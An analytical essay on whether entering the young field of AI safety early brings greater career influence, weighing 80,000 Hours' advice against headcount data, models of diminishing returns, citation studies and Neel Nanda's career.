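# Entering a young field early for greater influence: the case of AI safety

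## What 80,000 Hours and Benjamin Todd advise about entering a field early

AI safety is research, policy and other work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field was small until recently. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good, and it has spent about ten years encouraging people to enter AI safety. Benjamin Todd cofounded it at Oxford and ran it for the first ten years of his working life. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview of May 2026, he explains that the name refers to the length of a typical career, 40 years of 2,000 hours each. The organisation now has over 50 staff, according to SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, and the Hoover Institution credits it with helping more than 3,000 people find careers on the world's most pressing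 problems.

Todd and 80,000 Hours hold that people who enter a small, fast-growing field early can gain skills, connections and influence that later entrants find harder to get. AI safety is their main example. Whether this is good advice for a given person depends on several claims, some of which 80,000 Hours states outright and some of which it leaves mostly to the reader.

On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd divided most AI safety work into technical research, government and policy, communications, and running the organisations that do this work. Much of the technical research deals with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), control (preventing damage from systems that don't) and interpretability (finding out how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour). The field's concerns include people losing control of very capable AI systems and a small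 group using such systems to take power.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours advises people to compare problems as well as jobs. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, adapted from a chapter of his 2026 book, Todd looks for problems that are big (much is at stake), solvable (extra work could bring a lot of progress) and neglected (few people and little money go to them, relative to their size). He multiplies these factors together, so a problem with a tenth of the scale can score the same as another if it is ten times as neglected. A problem that everyone ignores because nobody can do anything about it scores close to zero.

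Todd applies this method to climate change and pandemics. Philanthropists spend $6–10 billion a year on climate change and about $1 billion on pandemic prevention. Climate finance of all kinds comes to about $1.6 trillion, while total spending against the worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Todd thinks a pandemic that kills over 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as warming above 6ºC. He still ranks pandemics higher, partly because he thinks an engineered one could be far deadlier and partly because so much less money goes to preventing pandemics.

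The same reasoning leads Todd to a stronger conclusion about AI. He estimates that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health. Because they could also leave humanity extinct or permanently without power, he thinks working on them is plausibly 100 times more valuable than working on global health. This is a rough judgement, and someone who considers such a catastrophe very unlikely will get a much smaller number from the same test, because the result depends heavily on scale.

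### Career capital

The other concept is about the person and not the problem. Career capital is the organisation's term for whatever puts someone in a better position to contribute later, and 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, a chapter of its online guide, divides it into five components:

- Skills and knowledge, which the guide treats as the most important.
- Connections: future collaborators, mentors, friends and influential people.
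- Credentials, meaning anything that proves ability to an employer. A degree counts, and so does a good reference, a reputation or a body of published code.
- Character, such as integrity and sound judgement, which make other people willing to trust someone.
- Runway, or how long a person could live comfortably with no income.

The advice about timing comes closest to a general rule in this chapter. Todd writes that to become very good at something, people need a match with their talents, a good learning environment, years of practice, and to be in the right place at the right time. On the last of these, he writes that high-flyers were often lucky enough to have "got in early" with a company, technology or creative scene that was about to grow, where they picked up skills and connections faster than they might have elsewhere.

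He then suggests questions that could improve a reader's luck. What are the most talented people you know interested in? Which areas are new and growing rapidly? Has some project or idea kept succeeding more than you expected? What are people unfairly biased against working on? He contrasts new fields with established ones such as law, academia and the arts, where a newcomer faces "a long slog" against many other qualified people.

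This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Elsewhere in the chapter, Todd draws on studies of earnings, startup founders and the age at which researchers do their best work. For the value of getting in early, he offers only the observation about high-flyers. That observation starts from people who succeeded and leaves out those who joined a promising industry early but never saw it grow, so it can't show how often entering early leads to success.

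### The argument in steps

80,000 Hours spreads its reasoning over several texts written for different purposes. Put together, it comes to something like this:

1. One more person makes a bigger difference where few people already work on a problem.
2. In a growing field senior positions open quickly, so a capable newcomer can rise faster than in an established one.
3. The first people to work seriously on a subject become the ones whom others consult, and so gain a say in its norms and its research agenda (the questions and methods that the field treats as worth working on).
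4. So a capable person should look for a field that is small now and about to grow.

The claim about the extra person has the clearest support. Todd recommends neglected problems because an extra person can do the most there, and he tells readers who switch to AI that they could be "among the first 10,000 people" working on the transition. 80,000 Hours' 2025 article *The case for prioritising AI risks* uses nearly the same words.

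The advice on fast promotion is more scattered. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* says people can rise quickly in small, growing organisations because they don't have to wait for a senior colleague to retire. That doesn't require a young field, since a small charity can grow quickly in an old one. 80,000 Hours' career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* makes the claim about the field itself, saying one attraction of management and operations jobs is that the field is growing fast and good performers can advance quickly. The 2025 article adds a reason, which is that few people have deep expertise because the field was small until recently. 80,000 Hours thinks a newcomer can often find a job after about 100 hours of reading and conversations, and that someone with a quantitative background may reach the technical forefront in under a year. These estimates indicate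 how low the barrier to entry was in 2025, but not how far a person rises afterwards.

The career capital chapter says early entrants will gain skills and connections, but it doesn't say they will shape a field's norms and agenda. A reader can at most infer that from the value the chapter places on reputation and on knowing influential people. Todd comes closer to making the claim in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, where he proposes an institute for space governance, a subject he says almost nobody works on. He suggests that people would turn to that group as the experts once settling space began to look imminent. He also credits a couple of groups, including the research organisation Forethought, with making AI-enabled concentration of power a topic of serious discussion within a year or two. Both examples are about organisations with a subject nearly to themselves, and an individual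 who joins a field, even as its fourth member, can expect less influence.

In *New article* (2018), which announced a longer piece on doing harm by accident, 80,000 Hours states explicitly that anyone among the first to focus on a problem will have "a disproportionate influence on the field's reputation", on whether others join, and on early decisions with lasting effects. The longer piece, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, extends this to a field's whole trajectory. 80,000 Hours presents this influence as a warning in both pieces rather than as a benefit, though it can also be a reason to enter a field early.

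The phrase about the first 10,000 conveys well that few people work on a very large problem. It does little to support the claim about influence, because ten thousand people cannot all be the ones everyone else consults. To have that position, a person would have to be early in a much smaller part of the field.

The conclusion also depends on a forecast that the field will grow. A field that stays small creates few senior posts and attracts few newcomers who want advice. Growth would create those posts, but it would also make each further recruit less scarce.

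### How the advice on AI developed

80,000 Hours began with a talk at Oxford in 2010, to an audience of about two dozen. It first focused on global health, but it was aware of AI early on, partly because the founders had met Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, in Oxford. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that their early argument about AI was very broad: computing power was growing and would eventually suffice for human-level AI, which would be an enormous event even if it took 50 years.

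Many AI researchers thought it was silly to worry about an AI takeover. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared it to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Todd uses the remark to show how neglected the problem was then, and it also fits his question about what people are unfairly biased against. But an expert's scorn is weak evidence by itself that a problem is unfairly neglected, because researchers also dismiss bad ideas and outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart.

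Events in 2015 and 2016 changed Todd's advice. A group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI, and the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Todd took this as a sign that deep learning, the neural network technique behind AlphaGo, worked and would produce more breakthroughs. In 2016 he wrote what he now describes as a small call to arms, which suggested that it might be time to focus much more on AI. He did not know when powerful AI would arrive, but he argued that a trend existed, the stakes were huge and hardly anyone was working on the problem.

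Todd did not fully take his own advice. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, he said that he almost wished he had, and that people who did follow it are now "often really high up" in nonprofits, safety research teams and governments. In 2016 he chose to keep building effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because that suited his skills better, he was still very uncertain about AI, and a community of people willing to change causes could move to whichever problem turned out to matter most. These were reasonable grounds at the time, and someone considering a young field today may have similar ones.

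By 2023, hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a reader of his newsletter relayed the complaint that 80,000 Hours changes its career-altering recommendations too often, Todd answered that the best opportunities change with the situation. He thought the organisation had, if anything, been too slow to recommend AI more strongly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

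The 2016 prediction was right about AI's growth, and Todd was right well before most people, but this is only one case. An organisation that studies such questions full time thinks it reacted late to ChatGPT, so an individual should not expect to time an entry very precisely.

### Three meanings of "early"

Advice to get in early can mean early in the field's development, early in a person's career or well before powerful AI arrives. A 50-year-old civil servant who joins the few dozen people studying AI-enabled concentration of power is early in the field but late in her career. A first-year student in 2026 is early in his career, but if the shortest forecasts are right, AGI may arrive before he graduates.

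The premises above are all about being early in the field, which means joining while few people work on it and most of its growth is still to come.

Being early in one's career matters because career capital takes time to build and then helps for as long as a person keeps working. 80,000 Hours reports that work skills usually grow fastest between about 25 and 35, and that researchers and creative people tend to peak somewhere between 30 and 60. This is often a reason to train first, which can mean entering the field later. Todd gives the example of a person who has five years in which to be useful and could spend one of them becoming 30% more productive. Working straight away produces 5 years' worth of output, while training first produces 4 × 1.3 = 5.2, which is slightly more. In general, if a person has T years available and spends d of them training, total output rises only if the gain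 in productivity exceeds d/(T − d). One year of training must therefore raise productivity by more than 25% if the horizon is five years, 50% if it is three, and about 5% if it is twenty.

That calculation treats every year of work as equally valuable, but earlier years may be worth more in a field that more people are entering. If each year's work is worth 10% less than the previous year's, the gain needed over five years rises to about 32%, and Todd's 30% is slightly too small to justify the wait.

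80,000 Hours argues that the chance of building powerful AI is unusually high between 2025 and about 2030 and falls afterwards. It treats this as an additional reason to switch soon, which would apply even if AI safety were already crowded. Todd plans for several scenarios: AI automates AI research within a couple of years, it does so in the early 2030s, or progress plateaus, possibly for decades. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that a recent graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of leverage. Todd guesses that ten years of working one's way up in government could multiply a person's ability to help by 10 or even 100.

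He told 80,000 Hours that a person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage and neglectedness of AI work fall, and that the best year for impact is where the two curves cross. The crossing point is a little imprecise because the curves have no common unit. If impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability grows by the same percentage as leverage shrinks. A graduate who becomes 30% more capable each year, in a field where leverage drops 10% a year, has not reached the peak yet. An established professional in the same field who improves by 3% a year has probably passed it and should move now.

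Near the end of the podcast, Qureshi asks Todd why people shouldn't just enjoy the time that remains if all this is coming soon. Todd replies that nobody can guarantee a good outcome, but that people can do a lot at the margin to make one significantly more likely. He does not say that the listener can still be among the first.

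## Estimating how crowded the field is and what one more person adds

In September 2025 AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers (FTEs), up from about 400 in 2022. Two half-time workers count as one FTE. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy staff grew from 100 to 500.

### How many people work on AI safety

One researcher made both counts by searching for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, looking at their team pages and publications, and guessing how many people at each worked on safety. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 others. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year. This probably understates the growth rate, because the method gives every organisation its present headcount from the year it began. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety staff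 in 2010. However, some of the increase since 2022 comes from the later list including organisations that the earlier one missed.

The main objection is that this counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many academics do relevant work without using the label, and the list omits several Chinese institutes. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 FTEs, but a member of the centre would have said 18. Other errors inflate the count. One organisation appears twice, and a Cambridge centre is counted as 25 although someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. Each revision has raised the figures for earlier years, and one reader estimated from this that the true number might be 50–100% higher.

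If that is right, there were 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025, which fits Todd's figure of about 1,000 people doing research on control and alignment. When a newsletter reader asked him how many people work on misalignment, Todd was confident the number was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He based this on knowing the organisations, and he may have been including people who don't do research.

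As of April 2026 nobody had published a comparable count for that year. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Her estimate draws on how the AI companies are staffed. The 2025 list had only 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Starting from 1,100 people, the field would reach about 1,400 at the end of 2026 if it grows 21% a year, or about 1,700 if it continues to grow at the 40% a year implied by the two counts. Training fellowships could push the number higher, since 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish them in 2026, but it isn't clear how many stay in the field.

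Probably between one thousand and a few thousand people work on AI safety. Far more work on climate change, where the UK alone had about 690,000 full-time green jobs in 2023. The gap is smaller between AI safety and the building of the most advanced AI systems, which Todd estimates employs under 10,000 researchers.

### Logarithmic returns

To estimate the value of joining from a headcount, one also has to estimate how quickly the good opportunities run out. In *Part 4* of a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different one-off problems. As evidence, he used drug approvals, how costs fall as industries gain experience, and the history of research progress.

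A problem of unknown difficulty might take ten years of work or ten thousand. If all orders of magnitude look about equally likely, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of solving it. Cotton-Barratt extends this reasoning to a whole field. Going from 40 people to 80 then achieves as much as going from 400 to 800, which takes ten times as many recruits.

If total progress is proportional to log N, where N is the number of people, one more person adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/N. With 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, someone who joined in 2025 would add about 400/1,100, or 36%, as much as an equally able person who joined in 2022, if nothing else had changed.

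How far the marginal contribution falls as the field grows depends heavily on the assumed curve. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses curves in which the value of an extra unit falls as 1/N^η. Logarithmic returns are the case η = 1, where growth from 400 to 1,100 people reduces the marginal contribution to 36% of its earlier level. The funder Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns by default for its grants, but in 2021 it used η = 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. With that exponent, the same growth reduces the marginal contribution only to 68%. The exponent comes from global health spending, so there is no particular reason why it should apply to AI safety researchers, but the difference shows how much the 36% figure depends on assuming logarithmic returns.

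### What could offset the fall

Several things changed between 2022 and 2025, the simplest being the stakes. To cancel a fall to 36%, the value of progress would have to rise by a factor of 2.75. Someone who in 2022 saw a 20% chance that AI would become dangerous during their career, and now sees a 55% chance, has raised their estimate by that factor. Todd notes that since 2020 the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus has dropped from 50 years away to five. But people who already expected AGI soon in 2022 can't use this argument, because their estimate of the stakes had less room to rise.

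The problems are also better understood. Todd thinks there are now many concrete research projects that would probably help at least a little, so a newcomer can spend less time working out what to do.

Money is more plentiful too. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a really good new organisation can raise a lot quickly, and that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate about 80% of their equity. Under logarithmic returns, this may not make an additional worker more valuable. Suppose effective effort is the square root of the product of money and people, so that each makes the other more useful. Its logarithm is ½ log(money) + ½ log(people), so the value of one more person doesn't depend on the amount of money. Extra money makes each worker more productive, but it also uses up the easy work sooner, and here the two effects cancel. With a curve that flattens more slowly, such as the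 one for GiveWell, extra money would raise the value of an extra person.

The formula also treats people as interchangeable, which employers clearly don't. Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that measures what new AI models can do. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was short of people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. METR had 35 staff, compared with 31 in the 2025 list, and wanted to be many times larger. It was offering up to $503,000 a year. Other organisations struggle to find experienced research managers and heads of operations, and only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide decide where the field's hundreds of millions of dollars a year go. The formula's 1,101st entrant is much closer to a new graduate who wants to do technical research than to someone who can do one of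 these jobs.

The remaining offset is the growth of AI itself. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and by one rough estimate the workforce that makes AI more capable is growing by 30–40% a year. If every advance creates new safety problems, the relevant number may be people per problem. If problems also grew by 35% a year, they would have multiplied by about 2.5 in three years while safety staff multiplied by 2.75, so an extra person in 2025 would add about 90% of what one added in 2022. That figure is probably too high, because ten more engineers on an existing product don't create ten new safety problems. Still, the amount of useful safety work is unlikely to have stayed fixed while AI changed so much.

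### Returns that rise before they fall

William MacAskill, the philosopher who cofounded 80,000 Hours with Todd, thinks returns follow an S-curve rather than diminishing from the start. While people in a field are still working out where they can contribute, he thinks each additional person adds more than the one before, and returns diminish only later. His example is war between great powers, which he considers very important. When he raises it, people ask what anyone would do about it, and apart from suggesting something like policy on hypersonic missiles, he doesn't know either. He says people would be equally lost if AI risk suddenly became urgent and nobody had ever thought about it.

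The logarithmic formula overstates what the very first entrants achieve, at least if one looks only at their own results. It makes the value of one more person proportional to 1/N, where N is the number already in the field, so the first person's value would be infinite. In practice, that person may spend years on questions that turn out to be badly posed. The formula is best treated as a starting guess for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure, and often one does know something. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a great deal.

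Early work can be valuable if it brings in later people and money. An early million, for example, might pay for the evidence that persuades a government to spend billions. So a first entrant's contribution depends mostly on whether others follow and whether they would have come anyway.

MacAskill used the S-curve partly as an argument for staying with AI. The effective altruism movement had already done the initial work of learning how to work on AI, and he thought it should follow through. He also wanted some people to study which cause to take up next. Both conclusions make sense for a movement that can divide its people between them, but an individual has to pick one.

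### Objections to using neglectedness

Some critics within effective altruism would drop neglectedness as a guide altogether. They object that it is a stand-in for diminishing returns, which can set in quickly or slowly. A huge problem such as global governance involves far more worthwhile tasks than eliminating one parasitic disease, so it can absorb many more people before those tasks run out. People within a field also allocate their effort badly. One critic found that 4 of the 76 UK animal charities on one list seemed to focus on factory farming. A sensible newcomer to a crowded field like that could still find excellent work that nobody was doing.

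Another criticism of assuming diminishing returns is that some problems give almost no benefit until the last piece is in place. If making advanced AI safe is like this, and takes a fixed amount of work, then the thousandth contribution is as necessary as the tenth and returns don't diminish. This argument seems too strong for the field as a whole, since a better test for dangerous behaviour is useful even if nobody finds a complete solution, but it may be right about some parts of the theory.

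The critics are also right that a few people produce a large share of results in most fields. If someone would be ten times as productive in one field as in another, that easily outweighs a 2.75-fold difference in crowding. But the number of people still matters, because even if everyone chose projects at random, they would take some of the best ones by chance and leave fewer for the next person.

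Others accept neglectedness as a guide but argue that AI safety is less neglected than it looks. An estimate from around 2020 put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. Some of them study robustness (whether a system keeps working on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs) or interpretability, both of which matter for safety. Even assuming that such work was 80% less effective than research aimed directly at controlling very advanced AI, academia's estimated contribution was about as large as the dedicated safety community's, with a very wide margin of error. Sceptics replied that people working toward other goals rarely solve the core problems, and one credited the dedicated community with about 70% of the value.

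Counting the hidden work means that the field was more crowded all along but has filled up more slowly. If academics add the equivalent of 900 people now and did so in 2022 as well, the field grew from 1,300 to 2,000, and an extra person's contribution fell to 65% of its 2022 level rather than 36%. A newcomer now adds 1/2,000 instead of 1/1,100. Most other problems get unlabelled help too, so counting it should lower AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets more than they do.

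### Moving to a younger problem

When a field fills up, Todd's response is to look for the next one. He told The Cognitive Revolution that as a neglected problem attracts people, it becomes less neglected, and the early workers want to move on to something even weirder. He started to say that people should always be a step ahead, but corrected this to "seriously thinking about being one step beyond what's already accepted". When his book's editor suggested cutting some of these subjects as too far out, he took that as a sign to keep them.

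Todd counts only tens of people working directly on AI-enabled concentration of power, and a handful on digital minds, the question of what humanity should do if AI systems might be conscious. He doesn't expect anyone to solve the philosophy of consciousness in time, so he thinks the task is to find policies that look reasonable under several views of it before the public argument begins. On space governance, he worries that AI will make it possible to send out small self-replicating probes, and that whoever launches them first will claim other star systems. He also names gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems do what their users want but economic and military competition slowly pushes humans aside.

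If two problems are equally important and returns are logarithmic, an extra person adds about 33 times as much in a field of 30 as in a field of 1,000, because the value they add is proportional to 1/30 in the first and 1/1,000 in the second. Joining the smaller field would be equally valuable if its problem were only about 3% as important.

An S-curve can reverse this. A simple version sets progress at ½ log(1 + (N/K)²), where K is the headcount at which an additional person adds the most. Well beyond K it behaves like the logarithm. One more person adds N/(K² + N²), which gives:

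| Headcount at which returns peak (K) | One more person in a field of 30 | One more person in a field of 1,000 | Where the person adds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.0010 | Small field, by 30 times |
| 100 | 0.0028 | 0.0010 | Small field, by 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | Large field, by 17 times |

The two fields tie when K is the square root of 30 × 1,000, or about 173. If a subject needs fewer people than that to get past its confused early period, the small field is better. Nobody knows K for any of these subjects, and it could easily be different for each.

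AI safety's history gives a rough check on the logarithmic model. Someone who was around in 2015 recalls at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. Under the model, one more researcher then added over 30 times as much as one does in a field of 1,000. This is hard to believe for direct research results, because much of today's work studies language models that did not exist in 2015. It is easier to believe if a 2015 researcher also gets credit for some of the people who came later.

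Someone choosing between these subjects can at least ask whether each has useful work that a competent person could start next month. Concentration of power seems to have some. Researchers can look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and work out what companies should disclose about whom their systems obey. Space governance also has some well-defined questions, such as whether existing law sets any useful precedent and whether later arrivals could ever displace the first. Gradual disempowerment looks much less mature, and Todd says there are no convincing proposals for preventing it. A person who is good at turning a vague worry into a research question might do more there than anywhere else. Someone who needs a defined project and an experienced manager will probably add more in the field of 1,000, where such managers are scarce but exist.

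## Judging what early entry gives a person: position, reputation and a say in the agenda

A growing field keeps creating senior posts, and people already there can fill them. In a footnote to its chapter on which jobs advance a career, 80,000 Hours estimates how much this helps a junior employee. It imagines an organisation with one manager for every five juniors, where managers stay nine years on average and juniors stay three. During one junior's stay, about a third of the managers leave, which opens one post for every 15 juniors. If the organisation doesn't grow and never hires managers from outside, each junior has about a 1 in 15 chance of promotion.

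If the organisation doubles in size every three years, it also creates one new management post for each existing one. 80,000 Hours adds a 25% chance that the current manager is promoted. That makes 0.33 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.58 openings for five juniors, or about a 32% chance each.

Doubling in three years means growing by 26% a year, a little faster than the 21% estimated for technical AI safety. An organisation growing at 21% a year would be 77% larger after three years. It would have about 0.33 + 0.77 + 0.25 = 1.35 openings for five juniors, so each would have about a 27% chance of getting one. This is only an illustration, because it applies a whole field's growth rate to one employer, and part of a field's growth comes from new organisations.

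The calculation also overstates a junior's chances, because it divides the openings among the original five juniors, when an organisation that grows by 77% has nearly nine by the end. If all of them compete equally, the chance drops to about 15%. If outsiders also take half the posts, it drops to about 8%, compared with 3% in a static organisation that hires the same way. Growth still more than doubles a junior's chances, but an 8% chance is a weak reason to choose a career.

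Someone entering a small field also doesn't know whether it will grow. Based on 80,000 Hours' figures, a person who sees a 30% chance that their employer will double in size, and otherwise expects it to stay the same, has about a 14% chance of promotion.

### How early entrants shape an agenda

Promotion matters for a field's research agenda mainly because senior people make decisions about newcomers. For example, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has each mentor or research group rank its own applicants. Its summer 2026 programme, which MATS describes as its largest so far, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS (2026) analysed its selection process and found that interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills. A reference from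 an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference.

People who have been in the field long enough to be mentors influence who gets in and what newcomers work on. Newcomers learn their mentor's methods, and some later become mentors themselves.

Funders have a similar influence. AI policy organisations disagree about whether to push for major regulation or small improvements, and whether to campaign publicly or work quietly. When only a few such organisations exist, whoever pays for their first staff helps decide which approaches grow.

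Early entrants can also become the people whom others consult. Jeffrey Ding noticed that many people wanted to know about AI in China but few knew much about it. He began translating Chinese articles for a newsletter, which reached 17,000 subscribers. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now an assistant professor of political science and has testified to the US Senate. He didn't need a senior post to start, because few others were covering a subject that turned out to matter.

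Finally, early entrants write the works that later entrants cite. All these channels of influence can spread a bad agenda as easily as a good one. Citations are the easiest channel to measure, and researchers have studied them across many fields.

### Evidence from citations

In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) tested whether the first papers in a field attract more citations simply because they came first. He used a model in which new papers are more likely to cite earlier papers that already have more citations. The first papers get cited because there is little else to cite, and those citations then lead to more.

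In the model, the average number of citations a paper receives is r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1), where t is its place in the order of publication, from 0 for the first paper to 1 for the last. α describes how unequally citations are spread, and r is a constant that lets uncited papers receive their first citation. Newman estimated α = 2.28 and r = 6.38 from how citations were spread across 2,407 papers on network theory from 1998 to 2008. He then compared the formula's averages with the data without further adjustment. With these values, a paper 5% of the way through the sequence should have about 60 citations, and one halfway through about 5.

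The actual gap was also large. The first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations each, the second 10% averaged 26, and the last 10% averaged 0.08. The last figure is low mostly because those papers were new, so comparing the first two groups is more informative.

These data reflect some selection. Newman started from five early papers that were already well cited and added the physics papers that cited them. The most cited of the five had 2,623 citations, which account for about 11 of the 101. Removing that paper would leave a large gap, but the data still come from a field that took off.

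*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) found an even bigger advantage for the first paper in a field. The 1999 paper by Barabási and Albert that started work on scale-free networks (in which a few nodes have very many links) had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers would imply, close to the model's prediction of about 9.5. This is hardly independent support, though, because scale-free networks are part of network theory and the 1999 paper was one of Newman's original five. The extra factor also applies only when a field starts cleanly with a single paper, and nobody can plan a career around writing that paper.

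Newman's other two examples give mixed results. Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, showed a similar first-mover advantage over 24 years, but papers on adult neural stem cells showed none. Older stem cell papers did have more citations, but their age roughly accounts for the difference. Newman attributes the lack of an advantage to the work remaining part of a larger literature on neural stem cells rather than becoming a separate field.

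Being among the first to use a new label in AI safety helps much less if readers already have an established literature to cite. A paper on digital minds may compete with decades of philosophy of consciousness, and a paper on interpretability may compete with the rest of machine learning.

A late start doesn't rule out influence either. Newman compared each paper with others published at about the same time, and a 2006 paper with 63 citations came out slightly further above its contemporaries than the 1998 paper with 2,623. More late papers did well than the model predicts.

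In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects. They compared each subject's yearly ranking of its 50 most-cited papers with the next year's. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those that published 100,000. The ranking therefore changes a lot from year to year in a small field but stays much the same in a very large one.

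In large fields, new papers are also less likely to displace the work they built on, as measured by whether later authors cite the new paper without its predecessors. About 49% of new papers tended to do so in a field with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on famous papers, and that too many new ideas compete at once for any of them to spread.

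Time could explain part of this. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that a young field tries several directions, settles on a productive set of papers and then grows because of them. They still find an effect of field size after accounting for time, but they can't rule out this explanation.

AI safety has perhaps a thousand technical researchers, which probably puts it much closer to the small end of this range. If it behaves like other small fields, a newcomer's work can still reach the top, and the people there now can't count on staying. Their lead would become secure only if the field grew very large while their work was still prominent.

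These studies measure influence by citations, which are an imperfect proxy. Researchers cite a first paper partly to give credit, and sometimes to disagree with it. A grantmaker or civil servant may shape a field without publishing anything. The studies also track papers rather than people, so they can't show how much better off the same person would have been by entering five years earlier.

### Neel Nanda's career

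The best-documented individual case is Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda was finishing a mathematics degree at Cambridge and choosing between quantitative finance and a master's. After a call with the organisation's advisers, he instead spent a year on three internships related to AI safety, at Oxford, Berkeley and DeepMind.

Nanda then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, a leading researcher in the area. He left after a few months, worked independently and published a paper that a top machine learning conference selected as a spotlight. In 2022 he joined DeepMind as a researcher, and a few months later he took over his team when its leader stepped down.

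When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda in 2025, he was 26, had no PhD and had mentored about 50 people. Seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies, and others had jobs in government. The subfield had grown in four years from a small effort to one with hundreds of contributors. Asked how he had done so much so young, Nanda said it was "mostly luck", because in a fast-growing field a person can quickly become one of the most experienced in ways only loosely related to ability.

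His career fits the theory well. He entered a tiny field, a senior post opened, and he used it to train other people. But 80,000 Hours had advised him three times and chose to publish his story, so he may not be a typical early entrant. As with Todd's high-flyers, the evidence leaves out people whose subfield stagnated.

Ability is hard to separate from timing in Nanda's case too. Someone who could get three competitive internships and a job at Anthropic would probably have done well in finance or in an older part of machine learning. He also enjoys managing researchers, which he says many of his colleagues do only grudgingly, and this may have mattered as much as when he started.

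A fair test would compare people of similar ability who entered at different times, or who had offers in several fields and chose differently. No such comparison exists for AI safety. Even for science in general, *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* lists as open questions whether a team's size and structure affect when it enters a field and how well it does afterwards. Nanda's account is good evidence that early entry can lead to a senior position within a few years, but not of how often it does.

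### How hard it is to enter now

Someone who wants to repeat Nanda's path in late 2026 faces much more competition. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to finish in 2026, which is more people than the whole field employed in September 2025. If every programme accepted 3%, that would imply roughly 67,000 to 83,000 applications, many of them from the same people.

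MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications. For summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, or about 5%. Completed applications had nearly doubled in four cohorts, from 1,184 to 2,210, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* It was clearly easier to get in in 2022, though an equally able applicant's chances may have fallen by less than these rates suggest, since some of the extra applications are probably weak.

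Selection is also noisy. MATS found that the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows in three cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. These results cover only the people MATS accepted, so they don't show that its selection is no better than chance. They do suggest that one rejection is weak evidence of whether a person could do the work.

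MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished its program before 2026 now work in the field, though people who can pass its selection process might have found jobs there anyway.

The competition is mostly for junior research places, while organisations are short of people to supervise junior researchers. They want researchers who can work independently and mentor others, as well as heads of operations, grantmakers and research managers. Research managers don't need to be outstanding researchers. AI companies also need information security specialists, and few programmes train them. In policy, the scarcest people seem to be experienced political operators and those who understand both the technology and government, though policy organisations publish very little about their hiring.

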